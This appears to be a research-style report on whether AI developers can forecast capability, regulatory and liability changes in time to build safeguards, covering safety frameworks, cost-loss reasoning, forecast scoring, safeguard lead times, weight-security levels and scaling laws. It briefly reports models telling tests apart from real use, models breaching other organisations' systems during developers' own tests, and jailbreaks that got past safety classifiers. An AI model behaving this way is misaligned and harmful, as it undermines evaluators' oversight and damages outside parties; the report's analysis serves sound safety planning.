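# How far AI developers can forecast capability, regulatory and liability changes

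## What developers need to foresee and how a forecast is judged

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Such a model might help a novice make a biological weapon, or find software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Safeguards are any measures that developers take to reduce the risk from a model, such as filtering dangerous answers or protecting the model itself from theft.

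Safeguards take time to build, so a developer that waits until a danger has appeared or a law already requires a safeguard may finish too late. To start early enough, it has to forecast what its next models will be able to do, what the law will require, and who will pay if a model causes harm.

Many developers address part of this problem with a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of ability to safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and 11 other companies followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which the developer says it will need stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using chemical, biological,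 radiological or nuclear weapons. Of the 12 frameworks compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine set capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development if a dangerous ability emerges before the safeguards against it are in place.

These policies are based on the if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes this as a promise to have certain protections ready if a model turns out to have a certain capability, and to delay the model if those protections are not ready.

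OpenAI had to honour such a promise in the summer of 2026. *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, which the company published in April 2025, listed cybersecurity among the capabilities it tracks and set a "Critical" threshold above which a model needs safeguards even while it is still in development. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, would reach that threshold, at which it could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. Fiegerman's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company had paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Eleven days later that work was still on hold, and so was OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens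 AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI had named the danger sixteen months ahead but still did not have strong enough safeguards when it needed them.

### Capability, regulation and liability

Capability is easier to get evidence on than regulation or liability, because a developer can measure it. It can test its current models, test them again after more training, and extend the trend. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, warns that tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in the real world, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use. Still, developers have direct access to their models and usually know more about them than anyone outside.

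Developers can follow bills because legislatures work in public, although they cannot run tests on a law that does not exist yet. In California, a 2024 bill called SB 1047 was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. The governor vetoed it and convened a working group, which published its final report in June 2025. Sponsors had already proposed a new bill, SB 53, on 7 January that year, and it became law on 29 September. A company that followed these events had plenty of reason to expect some law on frontier models, but the earlier bill was a weaker guide to what that law would contain. The California State Assembly's analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and focused on transparency.

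A new statute also usually has a notice period between its adoption and the date its duties become binding. How much a developer can rely on that period depends on how fast its models are changing. Bengio and colleagues point out that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

Liability comes with no such grace period, because courts judge past conduct. A developer might release a model in 2026, someone might come to harm through it in 2027, and a court might decide in 2030 whether the 2026 safeguards were good enough. The developer can then change its next model but not the one at issue, so at release it has to guess the standard a judge will apply years later. That is hard at present. Bengio and colleagues note that tort, contract and criminal law already apply to AI companies, but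 find it unclear how well they fit, because victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firms that build products on it and the people who use them.

### Warning time against lead time

A forecast is useful to a developer if the warning time is at least as long as the lead time. Warning time runs from when the forecast becomes reliable enough to act on until the predicted change happens. Lead time is how long it takes to build a safeguard and put it into use.

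Suppose a safeguard takes nine months to build and the developer gets a usable forecast six months before a model crosses the threshold. Even if the forecast is accurate, the safeguard will be three months late. The developer can hold the model back until it is ready or go ahead without it. A vaguer forecast a year earlier would have been more useful.

A developer needs to know which question a forecaster has answered, because a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about another. Whether a bill will pass, when its duties will bind, and how much they will require are separate questions. The same distinctions apply to forecasts that a model will cross a threshold or that a lawsuit will end in damages. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 dealt well enough with whether cyber capabilities would become a concern, but the pause in August 2026 depended on when they would become one and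 how strong the safeguards would have to be.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) says that if-then commitments specify who acts and how, without any need to predict when. This holds for making a commitment, but less so for keeping one. A developer can do without a date if it is willing to delay release until its safeguards are ready, but to release on schedule it has to know roughly when to start building them.

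### Scoring a forecast

A natural starting point for a forecast is the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. If 5 of the last 100 bills on a subject became law, the base rate is 5%, and the forecaster raises or lowers the estimate from there based on what is unusual about the current bill.

A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a probability forecast was. Rain on a day with a forecast 20% chance of rain does not prove the forecaster wrong. But over many forecasts, events given a 20% chance should happen about one time in five. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match actual frequencies.

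The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average, across all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

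Good calibration alone is of little use. Suppose an event happens in 10 of 100 cases. Forecaster A gives it a 10% chance every time. A is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.09, which looks excellent, but A's forecasts don't help tell one case from another. Forecaster B says 40% in 20 of the cases, and the event happens in 8 of them. B says 2.5% in the other 80, and it happens in 2. B is also perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.0675, which is a quarter lower than the score from forecasting the base rate every time. This proportional improvement is the Brier skill score. It is a fairer measure than the raw score because rare events make everyone's raw score look good.

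To forecast a date or an amount, a forecaster can spread probability over the possible values. For a date, this is the same as answering a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the event will happen by March, by June or by September. Weather forecasters score such forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up the Brier scores of all those questions.

Few forecasting questions about AI have been resolved, which makes these methods hard to apply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), observes that nobody can check forecasters' record on the arrival of human-level AI, since it is a one-time event that had not occurred when the study was written. It adds that a forecaster may be well calibrated on short-term, precisely worded questions, such as whether a model will pass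 a given test score by a given date, and poorly calibrated on long-term, vague ones. A developer's questions fall somewhere in between. A good record of predicting test scores a quarter ahead is some evidence of skill at predicting a dangerous capability two years ahead, but it does not justify strong confidence.

### When early preparation pays

How likely does a change have to be before a developer should prepare for it? Meteorologists have a standard answer, the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to work by Ångström in 1922. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, set it out for users of weather forecasts. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution, *L* the loss it would avoid, and *p* the probability of the event. The precaution pays when

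*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / *L*.

Say that a safeguard costs 10 and would avoid a loss of 100. The developer faces these bills:

| | The event happens | The event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Developer prepares | 10 | 10 |
| Developer does nothing | 100 | 0 |

The ratio *C* / *L* is 0.1, so preparation is worthwhile at any probability above 10%. At 15%, a developer that faced a hundred such situations would spend 1,000 if it always prepared and lose 1,500 if it never did. Always preparing would be the right policy even though the safeguard would turn out to be unnecessary in 85 of the hundred cases. An event that a forecaster thinks unlikely can therefore warrant preparation if the safeguard is cheap relative to the loss.

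In the same example, A's flat 10% forecast gives the developer no basis for choosing between preparing every time and never preparing, since each costs 1,000. If the developer prepares only where B says 40%, it pays for 20 safeguards (200) and suffers 2 events unprotected (200), for a total of 400. Perfect foresight would have cost 100, so B's forecasts achieve two thirds of the possible saving, even though their gain in Brier score looks modest.

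Brier scores do not always closely track how useful forecasts are to a developer. Palmer and Richardson explain that the Brier skill score equals the average value of a set of forecasts to users whose cost-loss ratios range from 0 to 1. A developer is only one such user, and often has a low ratio. Saying 2% when the true chance is 20% worsens the average Brier score by about 0.03, as does saying 50% when the true chance is 68%. But only the first error changes the decision of a developer that acts when the chance is above 10%.

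The rule also determines when a forecast is reliable enough to act on, and so when warning time begins. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a model crossing some threshold at 5% two years ahead, 15% at eighteen months, 40% at nine months and 80% at three months. A developer with a ratio of 10% starts work eighteen months ahead, while one that waits until the chance exceeds 50% starts less than nine months ahead. If the safeguard takes a year, only the developer that acted at 15% will have it ready in time.

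*L* has to be the loss that the safeguard would avoid. If the safeguard would stop only half the damage, the avoided loss in the example falls to 50 and the necessary probability rises to 20%. A safeguard introduced after the event may avoid very little.

### Where the rule gives out

Some losses have no agreed price. Palmer and Richardson include human suffering in *L*, but they have to assume that someone can, in principle, put a number on it. That assumption is harder to defend for the harms that worry frontier developers. California, for example, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage. A developer can partly avoid the problem by calculating how bad a disaster would have to be to justify a safeguard. If the safeguard costs 10 and the chance of disaster is 1%, it is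 worthwhile if the disaster would be worse than 1,000. Judging whether it would be is often easier than pricing it exactly.

The calculation also depends on whose losses are counted. Many harms from AI fall on outsiders, and Bengio and colleagues list this among the reasons why companies may invest too little in reducing them. If a disaster would cost society 100 but the developer only 5, the developer would lose money on a safeguard that costs 10, however likely the disaster. Liability changes this by shifting the loss to the developer, which is one reason to forecast liability as well as capability.

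The rule minimises the average loss over many repetitions, but a company may not survive a single very large loss. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) models a hazard that occurs one day in thirty, with a cost-loss ratio of one tenth, which it gives as typical for users of weather warnings. The warning system should raise a false alarm on about 8% of days without the hazard to minimise the average loss, but on about 23% of them to keep very large losses as small as possible. Avoiding ruin therefore justifies more unnecessary preparation than the rule allows. The model assumes repeated, independent events with a steady base rate, which hardly describes a run of AI models each built on the last, so the direction of the result applies to AI developers better than the figures do.

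However, repeated false alarms can make people less likely to heed warnings. Roulston and Smith (2004) added this effect to the cost-loss model and found that it can then be better to warn only at a probability above *C* / *L*. An AI company's engineers may well react the same way if their managers keep ordering safeguards against dangers that don't appear. Whether a developer should set its threshold above or below *C* / *L* depends on whether it has more to fear from a single catastrophe or from staff ignoring its warnings.

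The hardest problem is that developers may prepare for the wrong danger. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* criticises "predict-then-act" planning, in which planners rank a few specific threats and prepare for those. It argues that AI failures are too unpredictable for such a list to be trusted. Suppose there is a 40% chance that one of five serious dangers will appear, and all five are equally likely. Each has a probability of only 8%, so a safeguard against just one of them fails the 10% test. A safeguard that worked against all five would pass at almost four times the price.

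Safety frameworks usually treat the cyber threat as a malicious person who uses a model to mount attacks. But in 2026, in the weeks around the Astra announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that their models had breached other organisations' systems during the companies' own tests, with no malicious user involved. A filter that refuses requests from criminals would not prevent such breaches. OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) alone to contain highly capable models, and it now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

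Sarma and colleagues recommend first funding work that is useful in many possible futures, such as safety research and the capacity to test models. They also give the case against taking this too far. Anyone can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a remote catastrophe, and money spent on that precaution can't go to existing problems. A broad safeguard still has to be justified in the same way as a narrow one, with a cost, a probability and an estimate of the loss it would avoid.

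## How long safety measures take to prepare

The best-documented lead time for a safeguard is about 20 months, for Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic outlined them on 19 September 2023 in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), and put them into use in May 2025, when it released the model Claude Opus 4.

### Building ASL-3

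ASL-3 is meant to stop people with modest expertise from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is also meant to stop criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters.

In 2023 Anthropic was already preparing these measures and thought they might become necessary "in the next year or two". That forecast was about right, since by May 2025 the company could no longer rule out that its newest model needed them.

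The work took up most of the time in between. In May 2024, eight months in, Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described the main filter as research that the company planned to scale up. By October 2024, according to the company's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), its teams were still building a four-layer design. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, fell short of the capability threshold but did somewhat better than earlier models on tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to protect its next top model whether or not tests had shown a need, partly because it expected to have to refine the first version of the protections. That decision came about three months before the release of Claude Opus 4, so a company that started only then would have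 had about three months to do work that took Anthropic 20 months.

The filter is a set of classifiers, language models that read what users type and what the main model writes, and block anything that looks like help with a weapon. Anthropic first listed prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and uses that might be acceptable but come close to the danger, then generated artificial examples of each to train the classifiers. Next, it asked outsiders to break the system with jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get past a model's protections. In one public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past an early version on the first question, but only four managed all eight, after an average of 50 hours of work. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which gives these figures, cautions that the classifiers in the finished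 product are smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they may be easier to beat.

Reducing false alarms without making the classifiers too lenient was a large part of the work, because a classifier that blocks a vaccine researcher's questions loses the company a customer. Anthropic reduced the false alarms between the research version and the product, and set up a way to exempt organisations with a legitimate need, which required someone to vet them. The classifiers also had to be fast and cheap enough to run on live traffic, and to work on other companies' cloud platforms that sell access to Claude. Someone also had to look for new jailbreaks and retrain the classifiers against them.

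This work is too much for one team. In 2024 Anthropic had its security, alignment science, and trust and safety teams working on the standard, while others worked out which threats mattered and how to test for them. It was also building up a central team to manage the dependencies between these projects.

The security half of ASL-3 affected even more of the company. In May 2024, about 8% of employees were working on security or closely related work, and Anthropic expected the standard to change every part of its staff's daily routines. By May 2025, it had added more than 100 controls. Employees who needed access to the model weights had to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their computers would run only approved software.

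The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need more than eleven days at one megabyte a second, which gives the security team a chance to notice. But a company can't set a low limit until it knows what legitimate data leaves its systems and why. Anthropic had to trace those flows, and its *Activating ASL3 Protections* still called the limits preliminary when the company switched them on.

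Twenty months is only a rough guide to how long such a safeguard takes. Anthropic might have finished sooner under more pressure, and a company that copied its methods today probably would. But Anthropic had started on some of the security measures before September 2023, and it finished less than it had outlined. The original plan was to make theft very expensive even for states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) left out state programmes that target the company specifically. A revision in the same month as the release also left out "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons.

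### Changes to a safeguard that already exists

Once the classifiers were running, Anthropic could change them much faster. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic estimates that it can often adjust them against a new jailbreak in 1 to 10 days. Responding to an attack that exposes a basic weakness might require a new kind of defence and take weeks to months.

In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic cut off all users because it could not check their nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic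 achieved this speed partly by accepting a classifier that blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The speed also depended on staffing, since Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams.

OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that sixteen months may be too short, but it doesn't prove this, because a developer can name a danger before it starts building safeguards. It does show that a published framework is weak evidence of readiness. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its release, according to Anthropic (2026). But writing a policy is much quicker than building the safeguards it promises.

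### Security against states

The longest lead times are for protection against governments. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, in a 2024 RAND report called *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- SL4: ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies
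- SL5: those agencies' top-priority operations

They judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. SecurityWeek quoted a related finding that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, which is a problem for companies that serve models over the internet.

Anthropic's higher thresholds called for protection from state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross those thresholds within two years. In February 2026 Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the company's policy, said that he personally saw no plausible path to such protection in that time unless Anthropic paused development, potentially for years, or prioritized security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He was defending a decision to drop the commitment,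 so he had a reason to stress how hard it was to meet.

But people who want developers to reach SL5 give a similar timescale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what SL5 would require. Its authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the frontier developers. They aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and they think that requires starting now. They mainly want it to protect a company that is close to automating its own AI research, which they note OpenAI expects to happen by 2028. Even if the task force succeeds, SL5 may not be ready before the models that need it.

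The task force proposes that developers prepare the slow parts of SL5 years in advance, so that they could switch to it within six months of deciding to. The slow parts include buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, a system for vetting staff, and AI chips with security features that manufacturers need years to develop. This makes forecasting easier, because an early and uncertain warning may be enough to justify a suitable building. Developers can wait for a firmer warning before taking the most disruptive step, cutting the research network off from the outside world.

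Progress since RAND's report has so far been mostly in planning. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has tampered with. Their design also requires staff to carry large transfers of data between sites on encrypted physical media, which might rule out training a model across several data centres. Developers are also starting from a low level of security. In a talk called *Security*, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were only just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3.

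Anthropic's plans suggest that the gap will not close soon. In the May 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". It also postponed the first phase of its long-range security research from May to September 2026 to free people for a broad programme of smaller improvements, which it aims to finish by July 2027. Yet the company thought its models might be able to automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, so the improvements could come several months after that capability even if they are on schedule.

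### The time it takes to gather evidence

A developer also needs evidence that a model is dangerous enough to require a safeguard, and gathering it can take longer than preparing the safeguard. For biological weapons, some of the most direct evidence comes from wet-lab trials, in which people attempt laboratory work with or without a model's help and researchers compare the results. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind, but the results were ambiguous. The company complained that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies end.

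Claude Opus 4 came out only about three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so if a trial of the earlier model had taken six months from recruitment to results, the model would have been outdated by the time the trial finished. Slow trials are more useful for confirming a danger than for ruling one out. If the old model gave people substantial help, a more capable successor probably does too, but if the old model gave little help, the successor may still give more.

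In its 2024 review, Anthropic found question-and-answer sets relatively easy to design and quick to run, though they may not reflect real risks. Trials with human participants need good comparisons with experts and enough people to give a clear result. Simulated computer environments, in which a model carries out a long task by itself, were among the hardest tests to engineer, and staff had to check the model's actions by hand whenever a task involved the open internet.

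Even repeating existing tests takes time. Anthropic originally promised to test its most capable model every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late because its teams wanted more time to draw out the model's full abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

Anthropic's 2023 policy included a safety margin to allow for the delay. It measured progress in effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase, and it intended its tests to identify a model that was still a sixfold increase short of becoming dangerous. In the worst case, a model would narrowly avoid being identified in one round and grow fourfold before the next, when it would still be a 1.5-fold increase (6 / 4) short of becoming dangerous. This was meant to let training continue safely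 within the margin while the tests ran. However, Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one area to provide the margin, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence.

### Lead times compared

In the table, "measured" means the dates are known, though the work might have gone faster with more people or more urgency. Targets are estimates, and developers can miss them.

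| Safeguard or evidence | Lead time | Measured or estimated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3, from outline to use | About 20 months (September 2023 to May 2025) | Measured | Anthropic |
| ASL-3, from the decision to protect the next top model to use | About 3 months, after earlier work | Measured | Anthropic |
| Adjustment of a classifier against a new jailbreak | Often 1–10 days | Estimated | Anthropic |
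| New kind of defence against jailbreaks | Weeks to months | Estimated | Anthropic |
| New cybersecurity classifier for Claude Fable 5 | At most 18 days (12 to 30 June 2026) | Measured | Anthropic |
| Cybersecurity safeguards for Astra | Not sufficient 16 months after OpenAI listed the danger | Measured, but the start of building is unknown | OpenAI |
| Broad security improvements | About 14 months (May 2026 to July 2027) | Estimated (target) | Anthropic |
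| Preparation for SL5 | About 2–3 years from March 2026 | Estimated (target) | Thiergart and colleagues |
| Switch to SL5 after preparation | 6 months | Estimated (target) | Thiergart and colleagues |
| Wet-lab trial | Longer than the wait for a more powerful model | Observed, without a figure in months | Anthropic |
| Full round of capability tests | 3 months proved too tight; up to 6 allowed since October 2024 | Measured (3 months); policy limit (6 months) | Anthropic |

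## Predicting a model's abilities from smaller training runs

Before training a large model, a developer can train several small ones the same way and extrapolate from their results. Developers do this mainly to avoid spending a lot of money on a bad design, but it also gives them a forecast of what the large model will be able to do. Outsiders can make only rough forecasts this way, because they don't have the developer's training data or know exactly how it trains its models.

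### Forecasting the loss

Language models first learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, a stage called pre-training. The loss measures how bad the predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over text the model has not seen. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and perfect predictions would give a loss of 0.

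A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to the computing power, data or size used in training. A simple version uses only computing power:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *aC*⁻ᵇ

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run and *L* is the resulting loss. (Both letters meant something else in the cost-loss model.) *E* is the loss that would remain with any amount of computing power, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss that more computing power can remove. Its size depends on *a*, and *b* determines how fast it shrinks as *C* grows.

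Suppose a developer trains three small models, each with ten times the computing power of the one before, and measures losses of 2.50, 2.30 and 2.14. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.16, or 80% as much. If each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 80% as much as the previous one, the reductions total 0.20 / (1 − 0.8) = 1.00, so *E* is 2.50 − 1.00 = 1.50. With *C* measured in multiples of the smallest run, *a* is 1.00 and *b* is about 0.097. A run with 1,000 times the computing power of the third model is five tenfold steps from the first, so its loss should be 1.50 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 1.83.

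If the third loss had been 2.15, the same arithmetic would give an *E* of 1.70 and a forecast of 1.89. An error of 0.01 in one small run would thus cause an error of 0.06 in the forecast, which is one reason to use more than three runs.

A developer can also make poor forecasts from small models if it has not tuned them well. Small models are especially sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the results on a model with 268 million. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not find a reliable law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Even after thorough tuning, a developer may be too sure of its forecast. In *Conformalized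 Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow for runs larger than those in the data.

Loss forecasts can be very accurate when made with enough care. Marin, a project that trains models in the open, registered a forecast in advance for its largest Delphi model. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and took 300 times less computing power than the run itself. In spring 2026, the team forecast a loss of 2.252 for another large model before starting to train it, and the model reached a lower loss than that (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). For a developer preparing safeguards, overestimating the loss is more dangerous than underestimating it, because the model may be more capable than expected.

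### From loss to a test score

Nobody can tell from a loss of 1.83 whether a model can write software or help a novice make a weapon. The developer needs a second formula, which converts the loss into a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. An S-shaped curve is a common choice, because scores level off near 0% (or chance) at one end and near 100% at the other. One such curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(10(*L* − 2)))

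On this curve, the three small models in the example would score about 1%, 5% and 20%, and the large one 85%. If the developer had measured a loss of 2.15 instead of 2.14, and so forecast a loss of 1.89 for the large model, it would have expected a score of only 75%, ten percentage points too low.

The second formula is also less dependable than the first. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points to evidence that models with nearly identical losses can differ substantially on tasks. Lourie and colleagues cite a more encouraging result, that models with the same loss have the same abilities when trained on the same data. If so, a developer that improves its data between the small runs and the large one may no longer be able to predict task performance accurately from loss.

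The best-known forecasts of this kind are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. It based the forecast on small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the forecast was very close.

OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, from models with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It did not go through the loss this time, because it had found that the pass rates followed a power law of their own:

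−(average of log(pass rate)) = *αC*⁻ᵏ

where *α* and *k* are positive constants. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its forecasts before training ended. It published a chart for one group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

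This was a real success, but under favourable conditions. The formula works only on problems that every small model solves at least occasionally. The abilities that most worry a safety team are more like the 15 problems that OpenAI left out. The company also chose which forecasts to publish and kept GPT-4's computing power secret, so outsiders could not check the work. It admitted that some abilities remained hard to predict. On the Hindsight Neglect task, earlier models had got worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did better, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

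### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model has to get every one right. If the steps are independent and the model cannot go back to fix a mistake, its chance of completing the task is its success rate per step, multiplied by itself 20 times:

| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 98% | 67% |

*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, warns that pass-or-fail scoring can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get every one right. If its success rate per step rises from 80% to 90% and then to 98%, its success rate on the whole task rises from about 1% to 12% and then to 67%. At lower success rates, the developer might see no progress at all. On a test with 100 such tasks, models with success rates of 50%, 60% and 70% per step would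 very likely all score zero.

Taking logarithms removes the cliff, because the logarithm of the success rate on the whole task is exactly 20 times the logarithm of the success rate per step, so the two rise together. This is one advantage of forecasting the logarithm of the pass rate, as OpenAI did. But the developer still has to observe some successes. A model that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that each attempt by a frontier model costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000 in a UK AI Security Institute test where models attack a simulated computer network. At that price, 300 attempts would cost around $1 million or more.

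Scoring each step separately takes fewer resources and gives earlier warning. However, the all-or-nothing score can be the one that matters, because a cyberattack that fails at step 19 may do little harm. A sharp rise in that score can therefore reflect a real and very rapid increase in danger.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, and they collected dozens of examples. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, while one trained with about 2 × 10²² operations did much better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

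A developer can easily mistake a temporary failure for a lasting one. In a test called Word in Context, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but was trained with about eight times the computing power, later did better than chance.

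Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they argued that all-or-nothing scores jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly, much as in the 20-step task. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, finding that on six of their tasks the loss on the right answers was already improving while scores were still near chance, but this did not tell them when the scores would start to rise. They also pointed out that jumps occur in classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a label and partial credit is not the issue.

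Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probability that models place on wrong answers, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a model's probability for the right answer rises from 30% to 40%, but its probability for one wrong answer rises from 25% to 45%. The model now chooses the wrong answer, even though it gives the right one a higher probability than before.

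Du and colleagues argued that some sudden jumps in ability are real. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they found that models do no better than chance on some tasks until their pre-training loss falls below a threshold, and that this threshold remains when performance is scored on a smoother scale.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains only some of the reported jumps, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in smooth measures and in models' internal workings during training. Some of the disagreement is over what "emergent" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers use the word for sudden jumps and others for any ability that developers did not explicitly train for.

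Whether a developer's small models give any sign of a coming jump in ability depends on what causes the jump. If the cause is the scoring, a finer score can reveal the small models' improvement. If the cause is a threshold in the loss, the developer can forecast when its model will reach a given loss, but it learns where the threshold is only after some model has crossed it. A company that trails its rivals may be able to learn the threshold from their models, but the leader can't. Marin also relied on other organisations' models for Delphi. Its own models' scores stayed near chance below about 10²¹ operations, so it forecast the underlying probabilities and used the other models to convert them into scores.

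### How many tasks are predictable

Forecasts can also fail without a sudden jump in scores. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked 46 tasks from an earlier study for a predictable relationship between loss and score. Only 18 (39%) had one. In the other 28, scores got worse as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped, were too noisy, or showed no trend. The results also depended on details of the experiment. On the multiple-choice benchmark CommonsenseQA, the relationship was predictable for one study's models but not for another's, even though some of the models had been trained on the same data.

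The 39% figure depends partly on a strict definition of predictability. A task qualified only if its scores lay close to a straight line after a transformation of the loss. S-shaped curves counted as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate. Lourie, Hu and Cho also relied on existing data from two projects and accept that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties.

Researchers at Apple soon proposed one. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They skipped the loss and went directly from computing power to the score:

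−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^*α*

where *Q* is the score, corrected for guessing, and *A* and *α* are constants for each benchmark. If −log *Q* falls by 30% with every tenfold increase in computing power, a score of 20% becomes 32%, then 45%, then 58%.

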